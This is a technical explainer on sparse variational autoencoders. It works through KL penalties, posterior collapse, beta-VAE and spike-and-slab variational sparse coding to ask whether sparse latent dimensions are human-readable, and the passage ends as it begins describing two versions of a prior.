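# Sparse latent representations in variational autoencoders and whether their dimensions can be read

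## Latent dimensions and what switching one off means

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each input, such as an image or a row of measurements, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Each number in the list is a latent dimension. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the design. Researchers have since used it to generate new data and to look for structure in unlabelled data. The second use depends on being able to read the latent dimensions, for example to find that one sets the thickness of a pen stroke and another sets its slant.

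Sparse variational autoencoders leave only a few latent dimensions switched on for any one input or class, with the aim of making the representation easier to read. Whether this works depends on what "off" and "read" mean, and papers use both words in several ways.

### One digit through the model

In *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*, Asperti (2018) trained a VAE with 16 latent dimensions on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. An image of an 8, for example, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the model as 784 numbers.

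The encoder, the half of the network that compresses, passes the 784 numbers through successively smaller layers and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent dimension. These define a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over the values that the dimension might take for this particular 8. The code is therefore a range of plausible values, which is narrow where σ² is small. The model draws one value per dimension by computing μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Kingma and Welling wrote the draw this way to keep the randomness outside the network's own calculations, so that ordinary gradient-based training can still adjust the encoder.

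The decoder turns the 16 drawn values back into an image. For black-and-white pixels, it can output the probability of ink at each of the 784 positions. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) uses this set-up as its simple example. If a pixel of the original 8 contains ink and the decoder gave ink a probability of 0.9, that pixel scores log 0.9, or about −0.1. With a probability of 0.1, it would score about −2.3. The sum of these scores over all pixels measures how well the model has rebuilt the image. With a Gaussian decoder, which suits continuous data, the score is the squared difference between input and reconstruction, apart from a scale factor and a constant.

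The prior is the distribution that training pushes the codes towards. In the standard model it is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and it is the same for every image. After training, one can generate a new digit by drawing 16 values from the prior and decoding them. This works only if the codes of real digits fill the region the draws come from. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that decoding a point from an empty region produces meaningless output.

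What holds the codes near the prior is a cost. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another; it is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For a single latent dimension with a Gaussian encoder and the standard prior, it comes to

½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

Suppose the encoder places the 8 at μ = 1.5 with σ² = 0.01 in some dimension. The KL penalty is then about 2.9 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. With μ = 0 and σ² = 1 the penalty is zero, but the dimension carries no information about the 8, because the decoder receives a random number that was just as likely to be drawn for a 3.

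Training maximises reconstruction quality minus this cost. The resulting objective is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image and z is its code. The encoder gives q(z | x), the distribution over codes for that image. The decoder gives p(x | z), the distribution over images for that code. The prior over codes is p(z). E is the average over codes drawn from q(z | x), so the first term is the average reconstruction score. The KL term is the sum of the penalties for each dimension.

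The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the real image, which statisticians call the evidence. Ideally, training would maximise log p(x) itself, but computing it means averaging over every possible code, which nobody can do exactly with a neural-network decoder. Kingma and Welling show that log p(x) equals the ELBO plus a further KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of codes given the image. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed log p(x). Raising the ELBO improves the decoder's model of the data, brings the encoder's distribution closer to the exact one, or does both.

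Encoding information in a latent dimension raises the ELBO only if it improves reconstruction by more than it increases the KL divergence from the prior. Otherwise, the ELBO is highest when the dimension's posterior equals the prior. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) defines a dimension as informative if its KL divergence, averaged over the data, exceeds a threshold, and as collapsed if that average is close to zero.

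In Asperti's measurements, the encoder's means for one of the dimensions in use had a variance of 0.97 across the digits, while σ² averaged 0.009. The formula then gives an average KL divergence of more than 2.3 nats. For one of the unused dimensions, the variance was 0.00009 and σ² averaged 0.98, which gives roughly 0.0001 nats.

A dimension that matters a great deal for a few inputs and not at all for the rest can look inactive when averaged over the data. Sparse models aim to produce such dimensions, so their activity has to be judged separately for each input. A dimension is active for an input if it carries information about that input, and inactive otherwise.

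### Many features, few per image

The idea of describing each input with a few features out of many is older than the VAE and goes back to Olshausen and Field's work on vision in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (*Nature*, June 1996). They treated a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns, and conjectured that any natural image needs only a few patterns from a large stock. Their algorithm looked for patterns and weights that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty is larger when activity is spread over many patterns than when the same activity is concentrated in a few. If the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, for instance, it is 1 for weights of 1 and 0, but 1.42 for two weights of 0.71, which form a vector of the same length.

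Olshausen and Field fitted 192 patterns to patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of nature in the American northwest. Most of the patterns were localised and oriented, each at its own scale, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) also observed that the set of active weights varies from one image to the next, and that the penalty amounts to a prior on the weights. Both observations carry over to VAEs.

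The ELBO has the same form, a reconstruction term and a term that depends on a prior, so the obvious way to make a VAE sparse is to change the prior. *Variational Sparse Coding* (Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith, 2019) uses a spike-and-slab prior, whose samples are exactly zero with some probability and otherwise come from a continuous distribution. The paper cites easier interpretation as one advantage of sparse codes, but the 1996 letter supports that only indirectly. It showed that the code became more compact (the entropy of the weights fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits) and that the patterns resembled the responses of neurons. Nobody was asked to name a pattern, and an oriented edge is also much simpler than the style of a handwritten digit.

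### Four things that go by the name of sparsity

In Asperti's 16-dimension network, 8 dimensions were inactive for every digit. Setting them to zero before decoding left the generated digits indistinguishable from the originals. This is fixed sparsity, which in effect gives the model fewer dimensions than its designer specified. Tonolini and colleagues don't consider such codes truly sparse, because the same elements are zero for every input, and call this dimensionality selection instead. Someone trying to read Asperti's network has 8 dimensions to interpret instead of 16, but they are the same 8 for every digit, however simple its shape.

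Under adaptive sparsity, the set of active dimensions changes from input to input. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, give the example of a handwritten 1 from MNIST, which may need fewer dimensions than an 8. They also distinguish two kinds of inactive dimension. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has no random code and is trained to keep most latent values at zero, an inactive dimension is zero. In an ordinary VAE, it contains random noise from the prior, which the decoder has to filter out.

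Inputs of the same class can also share a set of active dimensions. Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025) argue in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* that we should expect this of real categories. In their example, all dogs have ears, but the ears differ in shape and size, so the codes of dogs should use the same dimensions with different values. Sharing dimensions within a class is separate from how many dimensions are active. For example, all the 9s in a data set could share three active dimensions or thirty.

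The decoder can be sparse instead of the code. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which each output depends on only a few latent dimensions, much as a film's rating depends on a few genres. Every dimension of the code may still be active. The method does not suit images, because a given pixel has no constant meaning across images.

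### What would make a dimension readable

The usual way to find out what a latent dimension does is a latent traversal. One encodes an input, changes one latent dimension step by step while holding the rest fixed, and decodes each version to see how the output changes. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives a clear example from a VAE trained on photographs of lemons with quality labels. As dimension 2 moved from −3.75 to 3.64, its lowest and highest values in the data, the decoded pictures went from close-up to distant, which showed that the dimension encoded zoom. The traversal also exposed a flaw in the data set, since close-ups tended to carry the label "bad quality".

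Lang and colleagues found that a single fixed range can miss the region where a particular input's codes lie, and a dimension may then look less important than it is.

Zoom is a factor of variation, a property in which the data differ. A code is disentangled when each latent dimension tracks only one such factor. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) still describes this as the main challenge in learning interpretable codes with VAEs. In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) observe that many researchers use the term more loosely, to mean only that the dimensions are statistically independent, while others mean that the dimensions match the true factors behind the data. Interpretation requires this match, which is harder to achieve because real data may have more factors than the code has dimensions,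 or no well-defined set of true factors. Mathieu and colleagues treat sparsity as a different structure that one may choose to impose on a code, so a code can be sparse but entangled, or disentangled with every dimension in use.

For a dimension to count as human-readable, three conditions have to hold, and an experiment can check each of them:

- the dimension is active when its attribute is present in the input;
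- changing the dimension changes only that attribute;
- the same name fits the dimension across inputs.

One can check that a dimension is active when its attribute is present by comparing the inputs that activate it with the inputs that have the attribute. This comparison is not very informative under fixed sparsity, because each surviving dimension is in use across the whole data set, whether or not an image has the attribute. Tonolini and colleagues make a related criticism of the established disentanglement methods, which assume that every feature is present in every observation and varies only in degree. That assumption is reasonable for slant but not for the crossbar that some people put on a 7.

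Traversals directly test whether changing one dimension affects only one attribute, and often it affects more. In the MNIST comparisons in *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* (2022), all the unsupervised methods mixed style with digit identity as each dimension changed, so a traversal that first altered the handwriting could end up changing the digit.

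A traversal starts from a single input, so it is easy to overlook whether a dimension's name fits other inputs. A dimension that thickens a 1 might tilt an 8, which a traversal from the 1 would not show. Names also do not automatically carry over to a retrained model. Lang and colleagues point out that the numbering of latent dimensions changes between runs, so "dimension 2 is zoom" applies only to one trained model.

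Latent dimensions that duplicate each other can pass all three tests. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) sorts latent dimensions by what their traversals show. Some captured nothing meaningful, some changed one factor cleanly, and some encoded a factor only together with other dimensions. Two dimensions that each changed one factor cleanly could also encode the same factor.

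Researchers hope that sparse VAEs will be easier to interpret. If 4 of 60 dimensions are active for an input, a person has 4 traversals to look at instead of 60, and each of the 4 may stand for one thing. Sangari Abiz and colleagues go further and call sparse codes "inherently more interpretable".

Having fewer active dimensions leaves less to inspect, but each one may still mix several properties. Suppose only two dimensions are active for an 8. One runs from thin and upright to thick and slanted, and the other runs from thin and slanted to thick and upright. Together they describe thickness and slant completely, which a single dimension normally could not do as well, but neither corresponds to a single property. Lang and colleagues make the general point that a dimension can carry information about the input without revealing what that information is. Mathieu and colleagues describe a more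 extreme failure, in which the codes of different inputs overlap too little and the latent space becomes a lookup table, with similar inputs no longer close together. In principle, such a table could fit on a single active dimension, and a traversal along it would pass through unrelated digits.

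## Why an ordinary VAE switches off the same dimensions for every input

A standard VAE has no component for switching dimensions off, yet half of the 16 dimensions in Asperti's digit model ended up inactive. The main reason is the KL term of the ELBO, which penalizes every dimension that carries information. The same dimensions are inactive for every input because the decoder applies one set of weights to all inputs.

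### What a dimension costs

The KL penalty for one dimension is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which simplifies when averaged over a whole data set. When the codes of all inputs together match the prior, the averages of μ² and σ² add up to 1. Asperti checked this for the 32 latent dimensions of two trained models, and the sums averaged 0.997. When the sum is 1, the first three terms cancel, which leaves an average penalty of −½ ln σ² if σ² is about the same for every input. With σ² = 0.01, that is ½ ln 100, or about 2.3 nats. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, arrives at the same quantity as an approximate bound on the information that the dimension can pass to the decoder, so the penalty is in effect one nat for each nat transmitted.

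At this precision, a dimension raises the ELBO only if it improves reconstruction by more than 2.3 nats per image on average. For black-and-white images, this is a small improvement. Raising the probability of a pixel's correct value from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.59 nats, so four such pixels per image are enough. A less precise code with σ² = 0.25 needs to gain only 0.69 nats. Training also adjusts σ², and a dimension becomes inactive when no value of σ² lets it improve reconstruction by more than it adds to the KL term.

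With a linear decoder and Gaussian noise, we can calculate when a latent dimension is worth using. Let v be the variance of the data along some direction, and let s² be the variance of the decoder's noise. A smaller s² makes squared errors count more heavily. At the best precision, a dimension that encodes this direction improves reconstruction by ½(v/s² − 1) nats and adds ½ ln(v/s²) nats to the KL penalty. If v is 100 times s², reconstruction improves by 49.5 nats and the penalty rises by 2.3. Both amounts shrink to zero as v falls towards s², and below that point the dimension is not worth using.

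Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived a related threshold without assuming a linear decoder. The state in which every dimension is inactive becomes stable once s² exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. When they tested this on artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the KL divergence of a VAE with four latent dimensions fell to zero as s² reached 1.

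Asperti made a working dimension inactive by adding Gaussian noise to it in steps, with one epoch of training (a full pass through the data) after each step. He measured the dimension's contribution to reconstruction as the increase in error when he set it to zero. At first the encoder spread its means further apart, which kept the codes distinguishable but raised their KL penalty. When the dimension's contribution fell below that penalty, σ² jumped towards 1 and the contribution collapsed. After Asperti removed the noise, the dimension came back into use, though this could take several epochs. He had to keep the already inactive dimensions switched off throughout, since otherwise the network would have reactivated one to compensate.

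Researchers disagree about which part of the KL term switches dimensions off. Asperti found that the sparsity disappeared when he replaced the KL term with a penalty on the squares of the latent values, and he concluded that the pull of σ² towards 1 was responsible. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, attribute it to the pull of the means towards zero. Asperti's result does not rule this out. Without the variance terms, nothing penalises the encoder for shrinking its noise along with its means, and the decoder can scale both back up, so the penalty on the squares has little effect.

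### Why the choice is the same for every input

The KL cost is computed separately for each image, so it would allow a dimension to be on for an 8 and off for a 1. Lu and colleagues locate the obstacle in the decoder and demonstrate it with a linear one, which rebuilds the image as Wz. Each latent dimension j multiplies its own column wⱼ of the weight matrix W. Averaged over the random draws, and leaving out a constant, the reconstruction penalty for an image x is

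‖x − Wμ‖² / 2s² + Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖wⱼ‖² / 2s².

The left-hand term is the error that would remain without any noise in the code. The sum is the error that the noise adds, with one term per dimension. An active dimension adds little, because its σ² is about as small as s². An inactive one sends the decoder pure noise with σ² = 1 and adds ‖wⱼ‖²/2s², which grows without limit as training drives s² towards zero. The only way to avoid this is to set wⱼ to zero. Since W is the same for all inputs, a column that is zero for a 1 is also zero for an 8, so neither can use that dimension.

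Suppose that a dimension encodes the crossbar on a 7, that its decoder column has length 1, and that the decoder noise variance s² is 0.01. Switching the dimension off for an image without a crossbar would add a random amount of crossbar to the reconstruction, which would add 50 nats to the loss. Leaving it on, with μ = 0 and σ² = 0.01, adds only 1.8 nats of KL divergence and 0.5 nats of reconstruction error from noise. So the dimension stays on even for images that have no crossbar. With any linear decoder, the best variance for a dimension with column wⱼ is s²/(s² + ‖wⱼ‖²), which is the same for every image.

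This arrangement works worst for rare attributes. If 5% of images have a crossbar and encoding it reduces the reconstruction loss by 20 nats on each of them, the average reduction is 1 nat per image. A dimension that stays on at σ² = 0.01 adds at least 1.8 nats to the KL term on every image, so the ELBO is higher without it. If the dimension could switch off for the other 95%, even a KL term of 6 nats on each image with a crossbar would average only 0.3 nats per image.

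Lu and colleagues tested the argument on 500,000 artificial points divided among three flat subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. Each subspace had 4 dimensions, so 4 active dimensions were enough for any one point. A VAE with 20 latent dimensions and a linear decoder used 13 of them for points in each subspace, close to the 12 needed to cover all three. VAEase, their modified VAE, used 4 or 5.

Most decoders are nonlinear, and a nonlinear decoder could in principle let different inputs use different dimensions. One or more dimensions would have to stay active for every input, both to help reconstruct it and to encode which of the other dimensions are active. The decoder could then multiply the noise from the inactive dimensions by zero. Lu and colleagues argue that this seldom happens because such a decoder is hard to learn and has to be far more complex than the data may require. A decoder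 with that much capacity can also fit a finite training set perfectly from a single active dimension, so the model may memorise the training data instead.

In a nonlinear test, the data lay on four curved surfaces with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, and the VAE used 17, 21, 20 and 19 dimensions respectively. The counts differ, so the active set was apparently not quite fixed, although a few borderline dimensions could produce differences of this size. All four counts were far too high, and the VAE used about as many dimensions for the 5-dimensional surfaces as for the 10-dimensional ones.

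Other researchers have seen the same pattern in trained networks. Nalisnick and Smyth (2016), in *Stick-Breaking Variational Autoencoders*, trained a VAE with 50 latent dimensions on MNIST and plotted each dimension's KL divergence next to the size of its outgoing decoder weights. Only dimensions with nonzero KL divergence had nonzero weights. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), a review of VAEs for sequences, covers two models of speech with 16 latent dimensions each. One had 2 inactive dimensions and the other had 12, and in each model the same dimensions were inactive for every example. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) defines a polarised regime, in which the same latent dimensions are active, and the rest passive, for every input.

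*Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) describes exceptions called mixed dimensions, which are on for some inputs and off for others. These can arise when a feature is present in only part of the data. In practice, though, researchers have labelled as mixed any dimension that fits neither of the other definitions, which may include ones that are moderately noisy for every input. A dimension's average σ² cannot distinguish the two cases. Asperti trained a model on pictures of one to three white tiles and found a dimension with an average σ² of 0.24. It could have been somewhat noisy for all the pictures, or precise for three quarters of them and off for the rest.

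### Posterior collapse and the count of active dimensions

In posterior collapse, the encoder's distribution equals the prior for every input, so the code contains no information and the decoder works without it. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines it as a local optimum of the ELBO and notes that it often occurs with flexible decoders such as LSTMs, networks that generate text word by word. A code adds little when the decoder can predict the next word from the previous ones. Some papers also use the term when only some dimensions collapse. Clapham and colleagues reserve it for the collapse of all dimensions, which is more useful here because a model with fixed sparsity may still have a very informative code.

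Many papers count the dimensions in use with a test from *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015). The encoder gives each latent dimension a mean for every input, and the dimension counts as active if the variance of these means across the data exceeds 0.01. The exact threshold mattered little in the paper's models, because the variances fell into two widely separated groups. In a VAE with 50 latent dimensions, 19 were active on MNIST and 28 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Removing the inactive dimensions changed the log-likelihood of test images by less than 0.06 nats in every model tested.

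Like the averaged KL divergence, this criterion can miss a dimension that is rarely on. Suppose a dimension is off for 99 images in 100 and has a mean of +1 or −1 for the other one. Its variance is 0.01, so it counts as inactive. A dimension that is on for half of the images counts as active, just like one that is always on. An inactive dimension can also still carry information. Clapham and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes of their VAEs and found that passive dimensions slightly improved accuracy once all dimensions had been rescaled to a similar size.

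Burda and colleagues also tested whether the training procedure causes inactive dimensions, since a unit can get stuck where it receives no useful gradient. They compared the VAE with a variant that draws several codes per image to compute a tighter lower bound on log p(x). On MNIST, the VAE had 19 active dimensions and the variant, with 50 draws, had 25. They then continued training each model with the other's objective, after which the VAE had 22 active dimensions and the variant had 23. Because the ordinary VAE objective had switched off dimensions that were already working, they concluded that the objective was the main cause and that optimisation played a smaller part.

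Later work attributes the collapse partly to optimisation. *The Usual Suspects?* (2019) constructs a collapsed state for encoders and decoders of any depth where the gradient is zero, so training could stall there even if a better solution exists. Demisse describes a feedback loop in which the reconstruction gradient can shrink faster than the KL gradient as σ approaches 1, and the extra noise weakens the reconstruction gradient further. Asperti had described much the same process eight years earlier, calling it a "vicious loop".

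### A heavier KL term

Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed the β-VAE in 2017 as a way to obtain disentangled codes. It multiplies the KL term by a constant β:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, this is the ordinary ELBO. In the linear case above, a direction in the data is worth encoding only if its variance exceeds βs² instead of s². Raising β raises this threshold, so the directions with the least variance drop out first. If β is large enough, no direction exceeds the threshold and the whole code collapses.

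Demisse trained VAEs with 30 latent dimensions on MNIST at three values of β. The table lists the results alongside the other counts for the same data set.

| Model trained on MNIST | Latent dimensions | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Asperti, fully connected layers | 16 | 8 |
| Asperti, convolutional layers | 16 | 13 |
| Burda and colleagues, ordinary VAE | 50 | 19 |
| Burda and colleagues, tighter bound, 50 draws | 50 | 25 |
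| Demisse, β = 0.5 | 30 | 18 |
| Demisse, β = 1 | 30 | 14 |
| Demisse, β = 2 | 30 | 11 |

A smaller β keeps more dimensions active, but at β = 0.5 the ELBO on test images was about 6 nats worse than at β = 1. A larger β increases the penalty on information equally for all inputs. It does not reduce the noise that an inactive dimension feeds into shared decoder weights, so usually fewer dimensions stay active, and they are still the same ones for every input.

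### Priors that set the number of dimensions

Another approach is to infer the number of dimensions from the data. Nalisnick and Smyth replaced the Gaussian prior with a stick-breaking process, which breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1, then a random fraction off what is left, and so on indefinitely. The lengths of the pieces are the latent values. If the first break takes half of the stick and the second takes 40% of the remainder, the first two latent values are 0.5 and 0.2. Later pieces tend to be shorter, and after enough breaks almost nothing remains.

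The number of pieces can vary between inputs, and Nalisnick and Smyth expected harder images to need more. They trained the model on a mixture of upright and rotated digits, with a limit of 50 pieces, and counted how many breaks used up 99% of the stick. Rotated digits took 28.7 breaks on average and upright digits took 27.4. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than they had expected. Upright 1s, surely the simplest digits, took 32 breaks, the most of any class.

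Even a larger difference would not have been fully adaptive sparsity, because the pieces come in a fixed order. An image that needs 27 uses roughly the first 27, and one that needs 29 adds two more. The prior mainly determines how many dimensions an image uses, so images of a 7 and a 4 have no natural way to use separate sets. The prior did avoid the loss of decoder weights, because a stick-breaking value can be close to zero without being filled with noise.

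The Indian buffet process is a prior over tables of zeros and ones, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. *Indian Buffet Process Deep Generative Models for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2014) uses it to infer how many features a data set needs. Each column has its own probability of containing a 1, and the probabilities shrink from one column to the next. If the first probability is 80% on average and each later one is on average 80% of the one before, the tenth feature is present in about 11% of inputs. Any finite data set therefore uses a finite number of features, and in this respect the prior also selects the number of dimensions.

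Every input has its own row, so one input can have features 1 and 4 while another has 2 and 3, which is adaptive sparsity by definition. However, the prior gives each column one probability, which is the same for all inputs. The prior alone does not guarantee that different inputs end up with different features, because the encoder determines which features each input gets.

### Useful for reconstruction, with or without a name

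If a dimension with σ² = 0.01 remains active after training, we can infer that it improves reconstruction by roughly 2.3 nats per image or more. This doesn't show that the dimension has a meaning, because neither term of the ELBO depends on whether a person could describe what it does. A dimension that mixes thickness and slant can remain active as easily as one that changes only thickness, and some rotations of the latent axes leave the ELBO almost unchanged.

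Asperti was more hopeful, arguing that the KL term makes the model concentrate on "the most important and disentangled features". His experiments support only part of this claim, because they measured which dimensions were in use and how the generated images looked but did not test whether a surviving dimension tracked a single factor of variation.

The counts in the table are another reason for caution. The number of surviving dimensions ranges from 8 to 25 and changes with the type of layer, the training objective and β. If each surviving dimension stood for one property of handwritten digits, the number should depend mostly on the digits.

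Inactivity is just as weak a guide to which attributes matter. Encoding an attribute improves a pixel-based score most when the attribute affects many pixels in many images. The dot on an i is easy to name but covers only a handful of pixels, while a slight shift of the whole character changes far more. Clapham and colleagues warn that strong regularisation can remove true factors of the data along with the noise. A person who reads only the active dimensions may therefore miss attributes that are easy to name, because encoding them for every input would have increased the regularisation penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error.

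## Variational sparse coding: a separate on/off probability for each dimension

When an ordinary VAE switches a dimension off for one image, the decoder receives noise in its place. In variational sparse coding, which Tonolini and colleagues presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in July 2019, the encoder gives each latent dimension its own probability of being on for each input, and a dimension that is off has the value zero. A zero adds no noise to the reconstruction, so the decoder can keep its weights for a dimension that most images do not use.

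Variational sparse coding uses the spike-and-slab distribution, which Mitchell and Beauchamp introduced in statistics in 1988. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, used it in a linear model of images. They objected that raising the usual sparse-coding penalty, on the absolute values of the weights, leaves fewer features active but also shrinks the ones that remain. In a spike-and-slab distribution, one parameter sets how often a feature is on, and others set how large it is when on. In one of their trained models, 99.7% of the on-probabilities were below 0.01.

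The earlier sparse coding model had to search for each image's features separately, using about 20 rounds of updates. Variational sparse coding trains an encoder to find them in one pass, and replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural-network decoder.

### From an image to a code with zeros in it

Fashion-MNIST is a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images of clothing. For a picture of a boot from this collection, the encoder passes the 784 pixels through a hidden layer and outputs three numbers per latent dimension: a mean μ, a variance σ² and a spike probability γ. With 60 latent dimensions, that makes 180 numbers for the boot.

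The name "spike probability" for γ is confusing because γ is the probability that a dimension is on, while the spike is the part of the distribution at zero. In *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020), γ is instead the weight of the zero part, so γ = 0.9 means that a dimension is off with probability 0.9. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (Solomon, Leburu and Chung, 2026) uses ω for the probability that a dimension is on.

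To keep γ between 0 and 1, the network outputs its logarithm and sets any positive value to zero. A raw output of −4.6 gives γ = 0.01, −0.105 gives 0.9, and any positive output gives exactly 1. When the raw output for an image is positive, a small change in it doesn't change γ, so gradient-based training cannot lower γ for that image through this output.

The model then draws a value for each dimension in three steps:

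1. It draws a number η evenly between 0 and 1. The dimension is on if η is at least 1 − γ. For γ = 0.9, this happens whenever η is 0.1 or more, which is 90% of the time.
2. It draws a value μ + σε from the slab, as an ordinary VAE does.
3. It multiplies this value by 1 if the dimension is on and by 0 if it is off.

As a formula, this is

z = T(η − 1 + γ) · (μ + σε),

where T is a step function, equal to 1 for inputs of zero or more and to 0 for negative inputs. *Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2016) has the same threshold rule, but with a slab that is uniform between 0 and 1, and one random number settles both whether the dimension is on and what its value is.

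A step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the encoder could not learn how to adjust γ. Tonolini and colleagues therefore use a relaxed binary draw, which replaces the step with a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−cy)), where y = η − 1 + γ and c sets the steepness. They raise c from 50 to 200 during training, because a steeper curve is closer to a true switch but makes training less stable.

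Because the curve is smooth, the decoder can receive part of the slab value even when a dimension should be off. For example, a dimension with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.05 should be off, but with c = 50 the multiplier is 0.076, so the decoder receives about 8% of the slab value. With c = 200, the multiplier is 0.00005, which is effectively zero. Draws close to the threshold still give intermediate values, but only about 2.5% of draws give a multiplier between 0.08 and 0.92 at c = 200, compared with 10% at c = 50. The KL term does not include this leakage, because it is calculated as if the switch were perfect.

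Solomon and colleagues point out that no finite c gives exact zeros. They use a true threshold to compute the code and the gradient of the smooth curve to update the encoder, a technique called straight-through estimation. The decoder then receives exact zeros, but the gradient does not quite match the function the network computes.

Given the image, the model draws each dimension's on/off state independently. If two dimensions could encode the same information and each has γ = 0.5, both are on in a quarter of draws and both are off in another quarter. The set of active dimensions is therefore stable across draws only when the probabilities γ are close to 0 or 1. Solomon and colleagues trained a stand-alone sparse VAE with 784 latent dimensions to restore MNIST digits with missing regions, and drew 30 codes for each test image. On average, only 2.6 dimensions were on in all 30 draws, and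 for some images none were. Anyone reading such a code has to choose a draw or work with the probabilities instead.

The decoder receives only the product of the on/off variable and the slab value, so its input is nearly the same whether a dimension is off or on with a value of 0.01. Suppose a dimension encodes hat width and its slab is centred on zero. "No hat" and "a hat of average width" then both give values near zero, and a smooth decoder can't produce sharply different outputs for them from that dimension alone. Separating them requires a slab whose values stay away from zero, or help from another dimension.

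### The price of switching a dimension on

The KL term of the ELBO now compares two spike-and-slab distributions. We first assume a fixed prior, in which every dimension is on with probability α for every input and, when on, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

A draw from a continuous slab has no chance of being exactly zero, so the value of z reveals whether the dimension was on. The KL divergence can therefore be computed in two parts. One part compares the on/off probabilities, γ against α. The other compares the values and counts only when the dimension is on, which happens with probability γ; when it is off, both distributions give zero and there is nothing to compare. For one dimension the result is

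γ · ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) + γ ln(γ/α) + (1 − γ) ln((1 − γ)/(1 − α)).

The first term is the slab penalty, the ordinary VAE penalty multiplied by γ. The other two terms make up the spike penalty. Earlier models with discrete latent variables mostly estimated such terms by sampling. Because the formula here is exact, training takes about as much computation as for a standard VAE.

Suppose α = 0.01, so that under the prior a dimension is on for one input in a hundred. For γ = 0.9, the spike term is 0.9 × ln 90 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8 nats. The table adds the slab term for a dimension with μ = 1.5 and σ² = 0.01. In an ordinary VAE, the KL divergence for that dimension would be 2.9 nats.

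| Spike probability γ | Spike cost (nats) | Slab cost (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 3.08 |
| 0.9 | 3.82 | 2.64 | 6.46 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 2.93 | 7.54 |

Staying off is almost free, and being on for certain costs ln(1/α), or 4.6 nats, before the dimension has conveyed any value.

From this we can work out when the encoder should switch a dimension on. Let G be the improvement in reconstruction, in nats, when the dimension is on instead of zero for a particular image, and let S be its slab cost before multiplying by γ. With everything else held constant, the ELBO is highest when

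ln(γ/(1 − γ)) = G − S − ln((1 − α)/α).

For α = 0.01, the last term is 4.6. When a dimension's improvement equals its slab KL divergence, the best γ is 0.01, the same as the prior. The best γ rises to 0.5 when the improvement exceeds that divergence by 4.6 nats, and to 0.9 when it exceeds it by 6.8 nats. G differs from image to image, so the best γ does too, which makes the model's sparsity adaptive.

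In the earlier example of a crossbar that appears in 5% of images, the dimension would now add 6.9 nats to the KL term on each of those images (4.6 for the spike and an average of 2.3 for the slab) and 0.01 on all the others. The average is about 0.35 nats per image, less than the average improvement of 1 nat, so the dimension is worth having.

The same arithmetic gives a reason to doubt that each active dimension will stand for one property. Once a dimension is on, encoding more information in it adds roughly one nat of KL per nat of information. Encoding that information in a second dimension adds the same amount, plus another 4.6 nats for switching the dimension on. A lower α raises this switching penalty, so it favors codes with few active dimensions but does not directly favor limiting each dimension to a single attribute. Mixing is discouraged by the difficulty of encoding two independent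 properties in one number from which a smooth decoder can recover both.

### Two versions of the prior

Tonolini and colleagues used the fixed prior in an earlier version of the paper, submitted to the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The version published at UAI has a more elaborate prior, and the two versions favour different patterns of sparsity.

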